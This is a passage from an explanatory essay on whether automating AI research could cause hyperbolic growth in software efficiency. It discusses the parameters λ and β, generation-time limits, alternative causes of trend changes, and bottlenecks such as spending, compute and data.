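Here A is the efficiency of AI software, or how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing power. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ measures how progress responds to more labour. At λ = 1, doubling the workforce doubles progress. Below 1, it less than doubles progress because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, a fixed workforce's growth rate halves every time A doubles.

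Once AI systems do all the research, the workforce grows with A. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = CA, where C is the computing power devoted to research. If C stays constant, substituting CA for L gives

dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β), with c = δC^λ

This is the general growth equation with an exponent of 1 + λ − β, so growth is hyperbolic if λ is greater than β. Kremer's model of world population has the same feedback loop, with people in place of software.

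The most prominent recent estimates come from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Li and colleagues quote its central values as λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, doubling A doubles the AI workforce, which by itself would make progress 2.6 times as fast, but new ideas also become harder to find, which halves the growth rate. Growth ends up about 31% faster, so each doubling takes 24% less time than the one before, compared with 10% less under AI 2027's rule.

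Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, if no other bottleneck appeared. Progress that takes a year today would then take about five weeks. On a hyperbola, the pace has increased tenfold when nine-tenths of the time to the singularity has passed, so the singularity would then be about two months away. Like Ord, they do not treat that date as a prediction.

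### How well do researchers know λ and β?

Growth accelerates only if the ratio λ/β exceeds 1. Chan and colleagues rely on Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data to estimate the ratio in three subfields of AI research, with central values from 1.2 to 1.9. Such estimates are very uncertain. The 90% interval that Li and colleagues used to illustrate infinite average waits comes from the same paper and corresponds to ratios from 0.727 to 2.094. The table shows what these ratios would mean if β were 1.01 and efficiency were doubling every 4.5 months at the moment of full automation.

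| Ratio λ/β | Where it comes from | Exponent, 1 + λ − β | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Wait for the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.727 | Lower end of the 90% interval | 0.72 | 21% longer | none |
| 1.2 | Lowest of the three subfields | 1.20 | 13% shorter | 32 months |
| 1.39 | Central values | 1.39 | 24% shorter | 17 months |
| 1.9 | Highest of the three subfields | 1.91 | 47% shorter | 7 months |
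| 2.094 | Upper end of the 90% interval | 2.10 | 54% shorter | 6 months |

The interval for the exponent is about 1.4 wide. In the earlier example of 14 models over three years, time horizons alone would give an interval about 0.6 wide for their own growth exponent. The two exponents describe different quantities, but knowledge of the mechanism is evidently no more precise than the time-horizon data it might replace.

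The λ value of 1.40 is also surprising, because it means that doubling the workforce more than doubles progress. Ord's version of the model caps λ at 1 because researchers get in each other's way. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, growth would be slightly slower than exponential. But if the data establish only the ratio, a λ of 1 implies a β of 0.72, and each doubling still takes 18% less time than the last. The ratio therefore determines whether there is a singularity, and the separate values affect how soon it comes.

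These numbers may not tell us which curve fits AI capability, for two reasons. The historical estimates come from a time when people did most of the research, and they may not apply to a workforce of AI systems. The model also tracks efficiency, not the difficulty of the tasks that AI can do. Ord calls the result a labour explosion and says that nobody has yet modelled an intelligence explosion. *From AGI to ASI* points out that steady gains in capability might require exponentially increasing effective compute. If so, capability would rise much more slowly than A, but it would still become infinite on the same date.

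### Can the feedback loop get fast enough?

The equation assumes that every gain in efficiency immediately helps to produce the next one. In practice, a company first has to design, train and deploy a better system. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and shows that growth can reach infinity on a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. If it never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period, and since each adds a finite amount, A stays finite.

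The generation time, meaning the length of one round of improvement, is different from the doubling time. If every round takes a year but multiplies capability by more than the round before, the doubling time shrinks towards zero, but there is no singularity. The rule dA/dt = A² produces a hyperbola in continuous time, but only a double exponential when applied in rounds of fixed length.

In Ord's analysis, a singularity occurs if and only if the lengths of all future rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite, so no gain per round, however large, can produce a singularity. But if the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite, and even a gain of 1/n in the nth round is enough.

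Ord doubts that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but these improvements soon run out unless the model itself gets better. A better pretraining process takes months, and a new generation of chipmaking equipment can take decades. Ord therefore expects growth to accelerate while automation shortens generation times, then continue at a faster exponential rate, and eventually level off.

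Suppose each generation doubles capability, the first takes a year, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, down to a minimum of three months. For almost eight years, capability would exactly follow a curve that leads to a singularity in year ten. Once generations reached the minimum length, capability would double every three months instead. No measurement of capability from those eight years would reveal the coming change, but a record of generation times might, so Ord recommends that AI companies report them.

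Li and colleagues reach a similar result with a different equation. In their model, the difficulty of new ideas depends on current software, but the research workforce runs on the software of D months ago:

dA/dt = c · A(t)^(1−β) · [kA(t − D)]^λ

where k converts efficiency into research labour. During any period of length D, the size of the workforce depends only on software that already existed when the period began, so it is finite. Growth over the period is then finite as well, and the same argument applies to the next period. Any fixed delay therefore rules out a singularity, whatever λ and β are. Growth can still be extremely fast. With a delay of three months and the central values from Chan and colleagues, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, which makes A grow as a double exponential.

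The proof requires the delay to stay fixed and all the feedback to pass through it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, replies that more efficient algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs cheaper, so companies could keep shortening them. Chan and colleagues write that training runs can now take three months or more, but that companies can improve an existing model repeatedly without retraining it from scratch. They find no direct evidence of how far companies could shorten training runs or how much they could improve a model without retraining it.

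These results are good reasons to doubt any fitted singularity date, but they are much less informative about the next few years. A delay of one day would rule out a singularity as firmly as a delay of three months, yet with the one-day delay, growth would stay close to the hyperbola until capability was doubling within days.

### Different causes of the same bend

An upward bend in the data would not show that this feedback loop is at work. *From AGI to ASI* divides the growth of effective compute, about 11-fold a year, into better hardware (1.5-fold), more spending on hardware (2.5-fold) and more efficient algorithms (threefold). If effective compute instead grew 18-fold in one year, any of three changes could explain it, and each would lead to a different forecast. Companies might have increased their spending fourfold instead of 2.5-fold. AI assistance might have raised the gain from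 algorithms from threefold to 4.8-fold. Or a new training method might have made models perform as if they had used 1.6 times as much compute.

| Cause of the speed-up | What happens afterwards | What else should be visible |
|---|---|---|
| Faster growth in spending | Growth stays at 18-fold until spending growth slows | Little change in progress per unit of research input |
| A new training method | Growth returns to 11-fold once every company uses it | A jump in models that use the method and none in others |
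| AI-assisted research | Growth keeps rising if better AI helps enough with the next improvement | Efficiency gains that keep increasing with the same staff and computing power |

Gains from one source can also hide a slowdown in another. Ge and colleagues suggest that rising costs slowed progress in base models, while reasoning training kept the overall trend going.

Investment may be part of the feedback. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which higher economic output pays for more research, which raises output again. If so, subtracting the effect of all investment would remove some of the acceleration that the theory predicts. But investment made in the hope of future profits can rise without such a loop, and can disappear if investors change their minds.

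The growth rate in Epoch AI's index nearly doubled in 2024. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI sped up research by 3% to 8% that year, which is far too little to explain the change, so reasoning training is a better explanation. Better training methods and AI assistance are both possible explanations for the later speed-up at Anthropic, which METR does not attribute to training compute.

Even proof that AI assistance caused a bend would not show that λ exceeds β. As AI systems take over more research tasks, the effective workforce expands rapidly and progress speeds up, even if ideas get harder to find so quickly that growth would fade after full automation. The trend during the years when automation is spreading is therefore poor evidence about the long-run curve.

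### Measuring progress per unit of research

The most useful new measurement would be progress per unit of research input, which compares gains in algorithmic efficiency with the human hours, experimental compute and AI labour used to achieve them. Chan and colleagues say that better estimates of λ/β require data on how companies divide research spending among staff, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI researchers. Companies currently report these figures voluntarily and incompletely.

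Total spending would not be enough, because each input may have a different effect. A company could estimate λ more directly by giving comparable teams different amounts of AI labour but the same experimental compute. To estimate β, it would have to repeat the comparison as its software improved and measure how much harder further gains had become. Ho and Whitfill also call for experiments in the article that contains their estimates, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

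These measurements would still cover only a limited range of A, and returns can change later, so Ord suggests also tracking whether returns are rising or falling.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI companies use AI in their research. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic figures showing that AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Some staff already describe this as recursive self-improvement. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger as saying that recursive self-improvement "in the broadest sense" is "a present phenomenon". OpenAI has said that GPT-5.3-Codex helped to build itself, and Google DeepMind has said that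 one of its models made its own training more efficient.

These statements could be true even if AI has only a small effect on progress. If writing code took a quarter of researchers' time and AI cut that to zero, research would be only a third faster. Hubinger's broad sense of self-improvement includes any contribution AI makes to its successors, but the model requires that contribution to grow faster than the difficulty of the work.

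By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's coding agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of its human researchers. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, research labour would have quadrupled, and a λ of 1.40 would imply progress about seven times as fast. Epoch AI's index shows no speed-up near that size, though models released by September largely reflect earlier work. An agent's workday is probably worth much less than a person's, λ may be lower, or other bottlenecks may be holding research back. OpenAI points to human steering and bottlenecks, and says that growth in its computing power complicates the comparison. Li and colleagues conclude that usage figures like these do not measure effective research labour or λ/β.

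Naam found that OpenAI's horizon on its own research tasks grew slowly between June and October, which also suggests that feedback has had a modest effect so far. Four months of data from one company cannot establish a lasting slowdown, but rapidly strengthening feedback should have made the agents better at this kind of work.

The closest estimate of the threshold comes from *The economics of recursive self-improvement*, a 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. Chan and colleagues cite it for the finding that productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it. If this is right, AI could already be improving itself without the acceleration being self-sustaining. The hyperbola in the theory would then describe a future period, so the theory would give no reason to expect one in the capability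 data collected so far.

More data may not end the disagreement. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found no consensus among experts on whether progress is more likely to accelerate or plateau. The experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so they can interpret the same figures differently. For example, someone who thinks labour limits progress will expect much more from further automation of coding than someone who thinks experiments are the limit.

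### What could slow progress down?

The best reason to expect slower growth is that present growth depends heavily on spending. Investment in hardware is growing 2.5-fold a year, or almost a hundredfold in five years, which no industry can keep up for long. If spending stopped growing and the other two sources of effective compute in *From AGI to ASI* continued as before, growth in effective compute would fall from about 11-fold to 4.5-fold a year, and the doubling time would lengthen from 3.4 months to 5.5. Shortages of electricity or chips would also slow growth, even if companies had the money, because factories and data centres take years to build. *From AGI to ASI* considers it plausible that growth will continue without major obstacles until at least 2030, citing investment in energy production and very large data centres, but equally possible that the current approach to AI will reach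 its limits by then.

Slower growth in computing power would not necessarily stop a feedback loop in software, since the hyperbola arises even when C is constant. Much depends on whether researchers need larger experiments as models grow. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis by Whitfill and Wu suggesting that software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at full scale, but researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small models, and better methods might let them extrapolate further. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed.

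Companies also need computing power for work other than research. In the model used by Li and colleagues, diverting a constant share of the AI workforce from research only delays the singularity, but diverting a growing share can prevent it. With the central values of λ and β, growth becomes merely exponential if the diverted share rises to 47% when software is ten times as efficient as today and to 85% when it is a thousand times as efficient. Li and colleagues consider diverting the workforce to safety work and beneficial applications, but serving paying customers would have the same effect.

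Training data could also become scarce. According to Chan and colleagues, internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, however, models can learn from their own successful attempts. AI research may allow this too, since an AI system can test a change to a training program and measure the result. Progress could lag in biology and other fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, even if AI research accelerated.

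Finally, some research tasks may resist automation. If a tenth of the work has to proceed at human speed, research can speed up at most tenfold, however capable AI becomes at the rest. Growth would accelerate as AI took over the other nine-tenths and then settle at a new rate. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to the remaining tasks quickly enough. In one of their simulations, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. That result depends on the assumed speed of automation, and Chan and colleagues say nobody has data on which tasks will remain difficult to automate or how much they will hold back the rest.
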